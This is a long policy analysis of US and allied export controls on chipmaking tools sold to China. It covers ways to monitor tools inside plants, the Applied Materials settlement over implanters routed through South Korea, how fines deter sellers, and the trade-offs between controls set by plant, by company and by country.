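A software cap has a major advantage over a relocation lock because it applies to every wafer that enters the scanner, including one brought over a bridge from the plant next door. But the plant could still get around the cap by splitting a pattern into more exposures. The cap would also hurt some mature production, since the tightest wiring in a typical 28 nm process is about 45 nm wide. Graphien calculated that an aperture limit of 1.1 would leave Yangtze Memory about 20 per cent behind its rivals in storage capacity and force it to replace all its masks.

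Licence keys are another point of control, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a key much like the machine it unlocks. If a toolmaker sold a controlled scanner with a key that expired every year, BIS could reconsider the sale at each renewal. It could not do so for a tool that needed no export licence for that plant, even if the tool's key also expired every year.

Suppliers can also question the owner during maintenance, because lithography, etching and deposition tools need regular calibration, replacement parts and software updates, as TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* notes. An owner can delay these questions by stockpiling parts or finding another source for the simpler ones, but not indefinitely, because some parts come only from the original maker.

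The most drastic control is a remote shutdown. ASML assured Dutch officials that it could disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report summarised in *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (NL Times, 2024). TNW (2024) adds that ASML could reportedly do this through the software updates that the machines need during maintenance, and that the company declined to comment. The report concerned EUV scanners at TSMC, and China has none, so it is not evidence that ASML can shut down an immersion scanner in Shanghai whose owner refuses updates. A shutdown is also a poor response to suspicion alone, because it would stop a mature line completely.

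### Proposals for chipmaking tools

Few people have published proposals for monitoring chipmaking tools from the inside, and most of the proposals are short. Miller's, from 2024, is the closest to the problem of diversion between plants. Miller suggested that governments require GPS-like tracking on complex tools, which would show them being "moved inside of China to different facilities".

The more recent proposals mostly come from people designing international agreements on AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would track lithography, implant and inspection equipment with barcodes or radio tags, check it through audits and inspections, and deny future supplies to companies whose inventories did not match. A radio tag identifies a machine only when a reader is close by, so it would speed up an auditor's count but would not raise an alarm if the machine were removed.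 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check whether plants are doing unauthorised production. A camera facing a wafer bridge would usefully add to the satellite images of SMIC's site, if SMIC allowed one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates monitoring chip plants and restricting their equipment as deployable now. It rates full production controls, modelled on the rules for making medicines, as feasible in the near term. The first rating seems too generous for plants in China, where BIS needs official permission even for a single visit.

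For checks after delivery, Washington has concentrated on AI chips. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025), the White House's July 2025 AI plan asked agencies to explore location verification for advanced AI chips, and asked for new measures to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools. Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would push for licences on servicing tools at advanced Chinese plants, but it would not make toolmakers fit sensors or share logs.

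The methods proposed for AI chips do not transfer easily. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one that times a chip's replies to trusted servers at known locations. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds there and back must come from within 1,000 km. That can help to show that a chip is not in China. Two plants 200 metres apart differ by only

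0.4 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 0.002 milliseconds,

which ordinary variation in network traffic would hide. For neighbouring buildings, a motion sensor in the tool is both simpler and more precise.

Offline licensing, which rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests for enforcing limits on a chip's user or location, transfers better. A chipmaking tool could similarly stop after a set period unless the maker issued a new code. Nobody seems to have published a worked-out scheme for tools, but the report's scanner figures show what the interval would be worth. Suppose an owner moves a scanner to a 7 nm line just after getting a yearly code. At 118,800 exposures a month and 35 per wafer, it could print

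118,800 × 12 ÷ 35 = about 41,000 wafers

before the code ran out. With monthly codes the figure would be 3,400. The cost to an honest plant is a risk of delay. One week without a code would cost it about 2,800 mature wafers for each scanner that it was using fully.

The usefulness of a renewal code depends on what the maker checks before issuing it. The maker gains very little if it relies on a customer's letter, but could learn a good deal by sending an engineer or reading the logs. The table rates the other measures against the main diversion routes, assuming that the owner has not tampered with them.

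| Measure | Tool moved after installation | Tool delivered elsewhere | Wafers from a restricted plant | Purchase by an unlisted sister company | Plant turns to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation lock | Yes | Yes, if the maker checks the site before first use | No | No | No |
| Location reporting | Yes | Yes | No | Weak | No |
| Tamper-evident seal and tool register | Yes, once someone looks | Yes, once someone looks | No | No | No |
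| Wafer or exposure counter | No | No | Weak | No | Weak |
| Recipe and wafer logs | Weak | Weak | Yes | Weak | Yes |

Almost none of these measures work against the fourth route, because no sensor can reveal who controls a company. Location reporting offers some help (rated "weak") because it could show that an unlisted start-up had installed its tools across the street from an advanced plant.

### Finding another plant's wafers

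Counting a tool's work is less intrusive than reading its recipes, but it can miss wafers sent from a neighbouring plant. In the earlier example, an advanced plant sent its neighbour 10,000 wafers a month for ten steps each, or 100,000 steps. If the neighbour makes 40,000 mature wafers a month with 400 steps each, its own wafers take 16 million steps, and the visiting wafers add about 0.6 per cent, which nobody would notice in a total for the plant. If all ten steps were immersion exposures, the count on the neighbour's scanners would rise from 400,000 to 500,000. That rise is large enough to prompt a question, but a plant with a lot of rework could give that as the explanation.

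Wafer identities would reveal much more. A wafer that belongs to the mature plant starts there as blank silicon and goes through all its steps in order. A wafer brought in from another plant appears partway through, gets an etch or an exposure, and leaves. An auditor could look for these incomplete histories using only coded wafer numbers, tool numbers and times, without seeing any recipes. The supplier or a neutral auditor could run the search inside the plant and take away only the number of unexplained wafers.

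Layer counts would help with a plant that had changed its own production, such as Hua Hong's Fab 6. If a wafer passed through immersion scanners 35 times, a claim that it was a 28 nm wafer would be hard to believe.

A determined owner could still defeat these checks. It could give visiting wafers false numbers, or use the same number for two wafers. It could also run the first steps on Chinese tools that reported nothing, so that even its own wafers first appeared in the records partway through production. The auditor would therefore need records from most of the line, which would require cooperation from toolmakers in several countries and access to the plant's production system.

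Plants would also have commercial reasons to refuse. A recipe can take years of experiments to develop, and a foundry's logs show how much each customer is buying. Competitors, some of which buy from the same toolmakers, would value that information. Coded numbers reduce the risk, but a Chinese chipmaker would still be sending a record of its output to a company subject to American law, which Beijing could forbid it to do.

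### Old machines and new customers

A tool with no outside connection can still have a lock, since the Japanese detectors work inside the machine and the code can come by telephone. Location reporting and log sharing, however, require sending data out. An owner who controls the network can block the signal, replay an old one or feed the receiver a false position. A toolmaker could make forgery harder by having the machine sign its logs with a secret key in a sealed module. Signing would not help if the owner fed the machine false wafer numbers, and someone would still have to visit occasionally to check that the module was intact.

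A rule that covered only new machines would miss the tools already in place. The American Enterprise Institute counts several hundred deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in China. If there are 400, and Chinese plants go on importing 90 a year, such a rule would cover 18 per cent of the total after one year and 40 per cent after three. Suppliers could fit detectors to older tools during service visits, and BIS could require this when it licenses spare parts. But American engineers no longer visit the advanced plants, so this would work mainly at mature ones. That is still useful, because diverted tools would come from mature plants.

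Buyers would accept a lock only if they badly needed the machine. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that AI chipmakers have already resisted location checks on their products. American toolmakers would have a stronger complaint if Dutch and Japanese rivals could sell tools without locks. Chinese chipmakers could also turn to domestic suppliers, whose share of the market is growing. This would be hard for scanners, since IAPS finds that China still relies on imported lithography machines, but much easier for etching and cleaning tools, where Chinese products are more competitive. Sellers could therefore impose locks most easily on immersion scanners, which are already the hardest tools to move, and would have the most trouble imposing them on etchers, which a plant could move more easily.

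## Acting on a breach

Evidence of diversion usually reaches BIS in fragments. An engineer reports a missing etcher, a ministry puts off a visit, or a laboratory finds a 7 nm chip in a new phone. Officials have to decide how to respond before they know which machine went where. Some measures need only a suspicion and cut off future supplies. Others need a proven breach and mainly penalize the seller, since the plant's owner is in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

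| Measure | What BIS needs | Who bears the cost | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending or revoking a licence | No finding of a breach | The licence holder and the plant it supplies | Sellers that need no US licence |
| Is-informed letter | An unacceptable risk | The sellers that receive it, and the plant | Sellers without a letter |
| Entity List entry | Specific facts and a committee majority | The buyer and everyone who supplies it under US rules | Machines already delivered |
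| Bar on service by Americans | Advanced production at the plant | The plant and the supplier's service business | The plant's own engineers and foreign ones |
| Fine | A proven breach or a settlement | The seller's shareholders | The buyer |
| Denial of export privileges | A breach, a conviction or an imminent violation | A seller and all its foreign customers, or a buyer | Machines already delivered |
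| Prosecution | Proof of a wilful breach | People and companies in reach of US courts | Anyone who stays in China |

BIS chose letters for the two Hua Hong plants in April 2026, when it had suspicions about future production but no breach to punish. In the largest case involving SMIC, BIS could prove a breach, and it penalized the seller.

### Applied Materials and the Korean route

Applied Materials builds ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. Until September 2020 it shipped them from there directly to SMIC, where engineers fitted an outer enclosure and a wafer-handling unit that came from Singapore. In spring 2020 the company's trade staff, expecting new restrictions on SMIC, began planning what they called a "dual-build" process. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it worked like this:

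1. SMIC placed an order, and Gloucester partly built the implanter's main modules.
2. Gloucester shipped these modules to the company's South Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the parts needed to finish them.
3. The subsidiary and a local contractor completed and tested the modules. One kind of module needed no work and simply waited in storage.
4. The subsidiary sent the equipment on to SMIC in China.

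Applied used this route only for SMIC's orders and went on supplying every other customer from Gloucester. It made its last unlicensed direct shipment to SMIC on 21 September 2020, four days before the is-informed letter arrived. The day after the letter, a manager told employees that they had to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea.

Applied submitted more than 100 licence applications for SMIC, including several for the implanters from October 2020 onwards. In January 2021 it was still waiting for a decision, and SMIC was hearing from Applied's competitors. Applied valued its implanter business with SMIC at $112–150 million a year and all its SMIC business at more than $1 billion. SMIC also pressed for the implanters, calling them the bottleneck in expanding SMNC, its Beijing subsidiary. The first machine left South Korea without a licence on 23 March 2021.

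Applied's trade staff believed this was legal. They reasoned that work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product, which could then fall outside US jurisdiction under the *de minimis* rule. They judged the transformation largely by hours of labour. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC automatically, and staff overrode the block whenever a shipment met their checklist.

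Substantial transformation is a customs law test that helps decide which tariff applies, and it does not appear in the export regulations. BIS reasoned that production had begun in the United States for a particular SMIC order, and that Gloucester had supplied virtually all the parts. Finishing and testing the equipment elsewhere did not make it foreign, so the *de minimis* calculation did not apply.

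Applied had some basis for its mistake. Collmann Griffin, a lawyer and former BIS official, told Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk research company, that the regulations cover "US-origin" items without defining origin, and that Applied had borrowed a test from a related area of law. BIS has partly filled the gap by saying that foreign assembly does not change an item's origin if it involves "little or no" foreign parts shipped from outside the United States, but this leaves open how many such parts would be enough.

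Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), a law firm's note, reads the order as describing active evasion. BIS wrote of a "misunderstanding" and did not charge Applied with acting knowingly, although 57 of its 61 charges against the design-software company Cadence in 2025 did allege knowledge. Both descriptions seem partly right, because Applied built the process to keep selling without a licence but apparently thought it had found a lawful way to do so.

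### Where the implanters went

BIS charged Applied with 54 completed shipments, worth about $118.5 million, and two attempted shipments, worth an estimated $7.8 million. The schedule attached to the charges lists the recipient of each machine.

| SMIC company | Implanters received | Value | Footnote 5 mark since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMNC | 29 | $63.3 million | Yes |
| SMIC Shenzhen | 10 | $22.2 million | No |
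| SMSC | 8 | $19.5 million | Yes |
| SMIC Tianjin | 5 | $10.0 million | No |
| SMIC Shanghai | 1 | $2.0 million | No |
| SMIC Beijing | 1 | $1.4 million | Yes |

About 71 per cent of the equipment by value went to companies that BIS later linked to advanced production or the risk of it. Eight machines reached SMSC, which has SMIC's main 7 nm line, between March 2021 and April 2022.

The seller committed the breach by avoiding the licence, and the buyer was the one named on the order. BIS did not allege that any implanter left the company that received it, and none of this is evidence that SMIC moved a tool between plants.

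Applied might well have got many of the licences if it had waited, since the 2020 listing left such tools to case-by-case review and BIS was then approving most applications from SMIC's suppliers. But Applied used the Korean route for all six companies, so BIS lost the chance to review the sales plant by plant, approving the ten machines for Shenzhen and refusing the eight for SMSC.

During the same period Applied also made sales to SMIC that BIS did not charge as breaches. It shipped some items that it understood to be outside US jurisdiction, and it kept supplying SMIC affiliates that were not on the Entity List.

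### The terms of the settlement

In February 2026 Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300. The law sets the maximum fine for each violation at $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Here the second figure was far greater:

2 × $126,250,150 = $252,500,300,

against 56 × $374,474, or about $21 million, under the fixed amount. The fine was the second-highest that BIS had ever imposed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) adds that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company. Arnold & Porter notes that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

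Applied must also audit its 2026 and 2027 sales of chipmaking equipment to China and send BIS each year's results by the following July. The audits cover equipment "subject to the Regulations", and the original mistake was to decide that some equipment was not. An auditor who starts from the company's own list of controlled shipments could miss the same kind of error.

The remaining term is a three-year denial of export privileges, which BIS suspended. If it took effect, Applied could not take part in any export of US-controlled goods, and nobody else could export such goods on its behalf. About 90 per cent of Applied's revenue came from abroad at the time of the violations, and its machines are in chip plants worldwide. The denial would therefore hurt Intel, Samsung and TSMC as well as Applied, so BIS would be very reluctant to activate it. The order lets BIS do so if Applied fails to pay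 or to deliver the audits, but does not mention a new violation as a trigger.

### The letters about SMIC's most advanced plant

BIS acted much faster after Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023 with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. Alper and Freifeld (2024), in *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, reported that late in 2023 the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters to American suppliers, suspending their permission to sell to SMSC. They cited unnamed sources, but one supplier, Entegris, confirmed that it had received letters and stopped shipping.

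The rules of October 2022 in effect closed advanced Chinese plants to American suppliers, but they let companies keep using the four-year licences they already held, so there were still permissions to suspend a year later. Entegris, which sells filters, gases and chemicals, supplied SMSC lawfully until the letters came. BIS could have suspended the licences in October 2022, since it did not need the phone as proof of a breach. McCaul called the delay negligent.

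The suspension also failed to stop all supplies to the plant. Solventum, a medical products company whose filtration business makes devices that SMSC bought, had its licences for the plant partly suspended in November 2023. According to Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026), Solventum still helped to supply 87 of the devices between December and January, and in 2026 it paid $1.6 million to settle this and a second charge.

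The damage the letters did to SMSC is uncertain. Lita Shon-Roy, who heads the market research firm Techcet, told Reuters that a sudden end to American supplies could interrupt production for three to nine months, depending on stocks. At 20,000 wafers a month, the plant would lose 60,000 to 180,000. But Shon-Roy thought the plant could get most of the chemicals and parts from China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea once it had tested them. It may have done so in advance, since many American companies had already stopped selling to it. CSIS estimated that SMIC was making 7 nm wafers in volume by late 2024, so any interruption was over within about a year.

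American machines were probably helping to make those wafers. Koc and Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC had used tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research for the Huawei chip. Those tools may have included the eight implanters from South Korea, though neither BIS nor the two reporters made that connection. The letters stopped new shipments but did not affect machines already installed.

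### Barring Americans from the plant

A licence requirement on goods does not cover a foreign machine with no American content, or the work of an engineer who repairs one. In October 2022 BIS therefore began requiring "US persons" to get a licence to supply or service even wholly foreign equipment at a Chinese plant that they know makes advanced-node chips. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the United States. A year later BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or a close partner country, so an American engineer at ASML does not need a personal licence. American companies still need a licence.

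This rule applies even without a breach or any action against a particular plant. If Applied Materials learned that SMIC's Lingang plant was making 14 nm chips, it would have to stop servicing the tools there unless it got a licence. The plant would lose the servicing, and Applied Materials would lose the income from it. ASML's engineers could stay unless Washington or The Hague adopted McGuire's proposal to restrict allied service too.

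Suppliers increasingly provide service through software, so they can break the rules without sending anyone to a plant. In October 2026 Lambda Research, a small American maker of optical design software, paid $2 million to settle 66 alleged violations. Its customers included SiCarrier, the toolmaker that reportedly helped Hua Hong with 7 nm research. According to The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), BIS counted automatic updates and maintenance among the violations, including updates available to a customer that was added to the Entity List after the original sale. A toolmaker with hundreds of connected machines in China could commit similar violations by leaving an update server on.

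### Whether fines deter sellers

The prospect of a fine deters a seller that thinks BIS may catch it. Suppose a sale brings a profit of 40 per cent of its value, and the fine is twice the value. The sale is a bad bet if

chance of a fine × 2 > 0.4,

that is, if the chance is above 20 per cent. Delay weakens this. Applied paid almost five years after its first illegal shipment, and at an interest rate of 8 per cent a fine five years away is worth about a third less today, which raises the break-even chance to 29 per cent. The sum leaves out legal costs, ruined careers and the suspended denial, all of which make the bet worse. It also leaves out the rest of Applied's SMIC business, worth more than $1 billion a year, which the company feared losing if it could not deliver.

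Most sellers pay much less than twice the value of what they sold.

| Company and settlement date | Goods and buyer | Value | Fine | Fine as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Wafers for SJ Semiconductor | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 |
| Exyte, January 2026 | Plant equipment for SMIC Beijing | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Implanters for six SMIC companies | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
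| Coastal PVA, spring 2026 | Brushes for SMNC and SMIC Beijing | $0.4 million | $1.7 million, suspended for a year | 4.2 |
| Bosch, June 2026 | Sensors and software for Huawei | $72.4 million | $36 million | 0.5 |

The GlobalFoundries figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the Coastal ones from Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026), and the Bosch ones from a 2026 Bureau press release. Coastal's multiple is high because the fixed amount of $374,474 applies to each violation, however small the sale. Exyte reported its own breach and still paid about half the value, which the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke presents as a warning. Compared with Applied's fine, though, Exyte's penalty also looks like a reason to report.

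David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that the present maximum fine is too low to punish violators or create a culture of compliance (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He compared the fixed limit of $374,474 with about $1.2 million for breaches of the arms export rules. The fixed limit matters more for brushes, filters and spare parts than for chipmaking tools, because the alternative limit of twice the sale's value is higher for any sale above about $187,000. A bill that Congressman Keith Self introduced in November 2025 would raise the limits to $1.2 million or four times the value (Office of Congressman Keith Self (2025), *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*). The maximum for a $2 million implanter would rise from $4 million to $8 million. Legislation to raise fines was still pending as of September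 2026, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

A higher maximum fine would not have helped much with the sellers that did not know the rules. Coastal had no formal compliance procedures, and a senior executive told BIS that the company did not know it needed a licence to sell brushes to the two SMIC companies. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary made a similar mistake about transfers within China. Training would probably prevent more of these breaches than larger fines would, but CSIS reports that the government's training and outreach have slowed.

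### A buyer that keeps its machines

SMIC urged Applied to ship the implanters, received 54 of them and paid no fine. The main threat against such a buyer is to refuse it future goods, but that threat is now much weaker for a listed SMIC plant because BIS already approves few licences for listed companies. According to BIS's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 for all listed companies.

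Chinese companies may also become less willing to help American sellers find out where goods are going. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told Kharon (2026) that until recently exporters could insist that Chinese distributors name their customers. Beijing has since told businesses to ignore certain US sanctions on oil refineries. Fisher-Owens expects such cooperation to become harder to get, although some distributors will still put their Western suppliers first.

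BIS has had this trouble with other buyers abroad. It renews orders against Russian airlines such as Ural and Aeroflot because they keep flying aircraft under US jurisdiction without permission. In the case of Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, it even ordered the return of Boeing 747s to the United States, and the order was ignored. Companies in other countries can at least refuse to service an airliner when it lands there, but they don't get that chance with an implanter that stays in Beijing.

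The settlement does not require Applied to recover or disable the 54 implanters. Its most lasting effect on them may come through a separate rule that forbids anyone to service US-controlled goods they know were exported illegally. Applied cannot claim not to know this about the 54. A smaller company that sells pumps or repairs power supplies would find it harder to tell whether a machine is one of them, because the published schedule gives each implanter's model, date and destination but no serial number, and SMIC already owned many legally bought Applied tools. SMIC could also order parts for an older implanter and fit them to one of the 54.

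## Controlling by plant, by company or by country

BIS can do very little about a machine that is already running in a Chinese plant, so its main power is to decide which machines get there. It can judge each plant by what it makes, refuse everything to a company whatever its plants make, or keep a type of tool out of the whole country. US rules already do all three, with the technical test applied by plant, the Entity List by company and the EUV ban by country. In late 2026 Congress was close to passing a bill that would extend country-wide control to more tools, above all immersion scanners.

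### The three designs compared

| | By plant | By company | By country |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must verify | What each building makes, how much, and whether its tools work only for that building | Who owns or controls the buyer | What the machine can do, and whether it is going to China |
| Diversion that remains | Every route, from moved tools to visiting wafers | Purchases by companies with no visible link to the listed one | Smuggling, spare parts, and machines already in China |
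| Lost sales | Smallest | Everything the company's mature plants would have bought | Largest |
| Effect on mature chips | Small, if officials judge correctly | The listed company stops expanding, but others can replace it | No new Chinese capacity for processes that need the tool |
| Allied consent | Allies must agree about each plant | Allies must adopt the same names | Allies must adopt the same list of tools |
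| Spur to Chinese toolmakers | Weakest | Strong at listed companies | Strongest |

Take the hypothetical mature plant that ordered ten immersion scanners and needed four. A reviewer with good information would approve four, and the plant would make its 40,000 mature wafers a month. A reviewer who believed an inflated forecast would approve all ten, and the six spares could print about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. Under a company-wide rule, BIS would refuse all ten if the plant belonged to SMIC and might approve all ten if it did not. Under a country-wide rule it would refuse them in either case, at a cost of 40,000 mature wafers a month. Refusing all ten is better than approving all ten if

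chance of diversion × 20,000 × harm from one 7 nm wafer > 40,000 × benefit from one mature wafer.

If officials think a 7 nm wafer does ten times as much harm as a mature wafer does good, the chance of diversion has to be above 20 per cent to justify country-wide controls. If they put the ratio at 100, the chance only has to be above 2 per cent. People who disagree about country-wide controls often agree about how SMIC behaves but disagree about this ratio.

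### The case for wider control

Patel and colleagues argued in 2024 that the United States should treat all chip plants in China as interchangeable. They say officials cannot control how a buyer uses a tool once it is in the country, because it is easy to set up a friendly company next door. They want BIS to presume that an imported tool is for restricted work until the buyer proves otherwise. In practice this would come close to a country-wide ban, since a buyer can rarely prove how it will use a machine in three years.

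They also point to a way to escape plant-level rules without diverting anything. When BIS first restricted DRAM plants in October 2022, the threshold covered the memory maker CXMT. A year later BIS changed how it calculated half-pitch, which put CXMT's unchanged process a nanometre or two on the permitted side. CXMT also began describing the process as 19 nm. A limit based on the machine would not have changed when the chipmaker relabelled its process.

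The claim that plants are interchangeable goes further than the evidence on diversion, since no government has published a case of a named machine moving from a permitted plant to a restricted one. That is only mild reassurance when BIS makes so few visits. A better objection comes from the number of scanners. According to an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times in December 2026, Chinese plants have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines by one estimate, more than double the number at the end of 2023. If these are immersion scanners that perform like those in the earlier examples, they could print

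340 × 118,800 ÷ 35 = about 1.15 million wafers a month at 7 nm.

CSIS estimated that SMIC's actual 7 nm output in late 2024 was in the low tens of thousands. If tools moved as freely as "interchangeable" suggests, the gap between potential and actual output would probably be much smaller. Most of the scanners are presumably used for mature chips and memory, and advanced production is also short of other tools and of engineers who can run the process well.

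McGuire makes a more practical argument for country-wide rules, which is that they are easy to apply and leave much less room for diversion inside China. He supports two versions, both of which the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*:

- **Ban every tool that can process 300 mm wafers.** Since all advanced production uses that size, no new machine that could help with it would be allowed in.
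- **Ban the tools that BIS already treats as chokepoints.** These are the node-agnostic tools in classes 3B993 and 3B994, which BIS now restricts only for certain plants.

An official could apply the 300 mm version from the machine's specification, but it is extremely broad. Most plants that make chips at 90 nm or finer use 300 mm wafers, which bring in over three-quarters of SMIC's wafer revenue. McGuire sees this breadth as an advantage. He estimates that a plant built only with Chinese tools could manage about 90 nm, so the ban would start at roughly the limit of China's own equipment. He also wants to slow China's production of mature chips, which he expects to rise from 34 per cent of the world total in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2027.

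Patel and colleagues disagree with him about mature chips. They think it is effectively too late to restrict older processes, because China has already built the capacity and its own tools are good enough to add more. Their argument supports banning tools that China cannot make, but gives little support for banning ordinary 300 mm cleaning or etching machines.

Scanners are the clearest example of a tool China cannot replace. Brown told ChinaTalk that lithography is the hardest part of chipmaking for China to reproduce. He doesn't expect it to make useful numbers of immersion scanners good enough for AI chips until some time in the 2030s. His think tank estimated how many AI chips China's scanners would allow if it solved its problems with etching and deposition. If China got no more scanners, but moved all its present ones to advanced plants and used them only for AI chips, it would make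 about a tenth as many as the United States through 2035. If it kept importing 90 a year, it might come close to parity in ten years under some scenarios.

The parity scenario depends on several things happening together, including a slowdown in American production. The first result is more useful for choosing a design because it assumes complete diversion. If Brown is right, a ban on new scanners would preserve most of the American lead even if every permitted scanner in China served a restricted plant. Officials would then have much less reason to track each scanner.

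### How allied sales undo an American refusal

A US refusal keeps a tool out of a plant only if nobody else will supply an equivalent. According to McGuire, the Netherlands and Japan broadly match the American list of tools that no Chinese buyer may have, but they control individual plants much more loosely:

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools barred from the whole country | Advanced-only tools | Much the same list, which leaves out some deep-ultraviolet scanners that only Dutch and Japanese companies make |
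| Tools barred from advanced plants | All tools, including ordinary ones | Certain advanced tools |
| Servicing at advanced plants | Barred for American companies without a licence | Mostly allowed |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Barred for most of the large ones | Allowed, except parts designed specially for tools under country-wide control |

If SMNC, SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, wants 20 ordinary etchers, an American company needs a licence to supply them and will almost certainly not get one. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, can ship comparable machines from Japan, which BIS exempts from its rules on foreign-made tools. SMNC then gets its etchers and the American company loses the sale. Patel and colleagues describe a similar problem with cryogenic etchers, which cut the deep, narrow holes in the newest flash memory at very low temperatures. Only Lam Research and Tokyo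 Electron make them, so if Washington alone refused licences, Tokyo Electron would get the Chinese market.

The House Select Committee's sales figures, as McGuire summarises them, show the effect. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to restricted Chinese buyers between 2022 and 2024 while their total sales to China grew by half, so those buyers came to make up at least

3 ÷ 1.5 = 2

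times as large a share of the two companies' Chinese business as before.

This is good evidence that the allied rules left restricted plants well supplied, but weaker evidence that allied companies took sales from American ones. The figure combines ASML's sales with Tokyo Electron's. ASML mostly sells scanners, which no American company makes, so its extra sales replaced nothing that Applied Materials or Lam could have sold. Only Tokyo Electron competes with them directly, and McGuire does not give its figure separately. The buyers were also expanding and stockpiling, and might have tripled their orders even if the Americans had been free to compete.

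The Dutch rules on immersion scanners are a kind of plant-by-plant licensing. The Dutch government bars the best models from all of China and licenses older ones for mature production. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, reports that ASML announced in September 2024 that the Dutch government would take over licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the American government. The newsletter presents this as proof that patient diplomacy brings allies into line. But by Brown's figures, China imported about 90 immersion scanners in 2025, the first full year under Dutch licensing, which is about the same rate as before.

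McGuire would end the exemption for the 33 allied countries until each adopts matching controls. He cites the precedent of December 2024, when BIS extended its rules on foreign-made tools and American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese plants fell over the next three months. This is weak evidence, because three months is a short period for such large orders and American toolmakers have more reason than ASML to obey the US government.

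### What wider control would cost

In 2024 the three largest American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment in China, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. McGuire puts China's share of each company's revenue at about 40 per cent. ASML's share fell to 29.1 per cent in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026 (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). The bill in Congress could still put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

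The Economist article in the Hindustan Times argues that losing Chinese orders would hurt not only shareholders but also Western toolmakers' lead, because those orders help pay for their research. Patel and colleagues think the industry exaggerates this harm, noting that American toolmakers had some of their best years after the October 2022 controls. Lam lost its largest customer in China, a flash memory maker, but recovered within a year. Applied Materials estimated in 2024 that the rules had closed more than 10 per cent of the Chinese market to it, yet it had just outgrown the industry for the fifth year running.

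This record is less informative about a country-wide ban than Patel and colleagues suggest. They name China as the main reason for the toolmakers' higher margins in those years, as buyers rushed to order before the next round of rules. The companies did well partly because the controls still allowed many of those sales. A ban limited to scanners and a few other chokepoint tools would cost American companies fairly little, since they make no scanners, but a ban on all 300 mm tools would remove most of the business that supported them in those years.

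Applied's finance chief told investors in 2023 that tools the company could not ship to China would go to plants elsewhere. If so, the chips would still be made, though probably at a higher price. That would weaken two objections to a ban, that toolmakers would lose sales and that fewer chips would be made. But it would take several years, because companies outside China would first have to build the plants. They might also build fewer plants than China would have, because some of China's demand for tools comes from state subsidies.

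In the meantime, buyers of mature chips could run short. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, by the Economist's figures, and could not expand that output without new immersion scanners. The supply of older memory chips would be hurt too, at a time when the industry is counting on new Chinese production to bring down very high prices. Existing plants would keep producing, so shortages would appear as demand grew. Advocates of a ban see China's large share as a reason not to help it make more of a chip that carmakers cannot do without.

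The opponents' most serious argument, which ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made in October 2026, is that a ban would speed up China's replacement of foreign tools with its own. The Economist article cites an estimate by Bernstein, a stockbroker, that Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for chipmaking tools rose from less than 10 per cent in 2021 to more than 25 per cent in 2026. But this growth happened under plant and company controls, which still let ASML ship about 90 scanners a year. Patel and colleagues expect Chinese toolmakers to take the easier markets whatever Washington does, because Beijing pushes its chipmakers to buy from them. They add that sales also help imitators, who can study the Western machines.

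A ban would therefore do the most damage where Chinese toolmakers are already close behind, since it would give them every customer in the country. They could take over the market for ordinary etchers and cleaning tools within a few years, but scanners would take far longer. ASML's chief executive said at the end of 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

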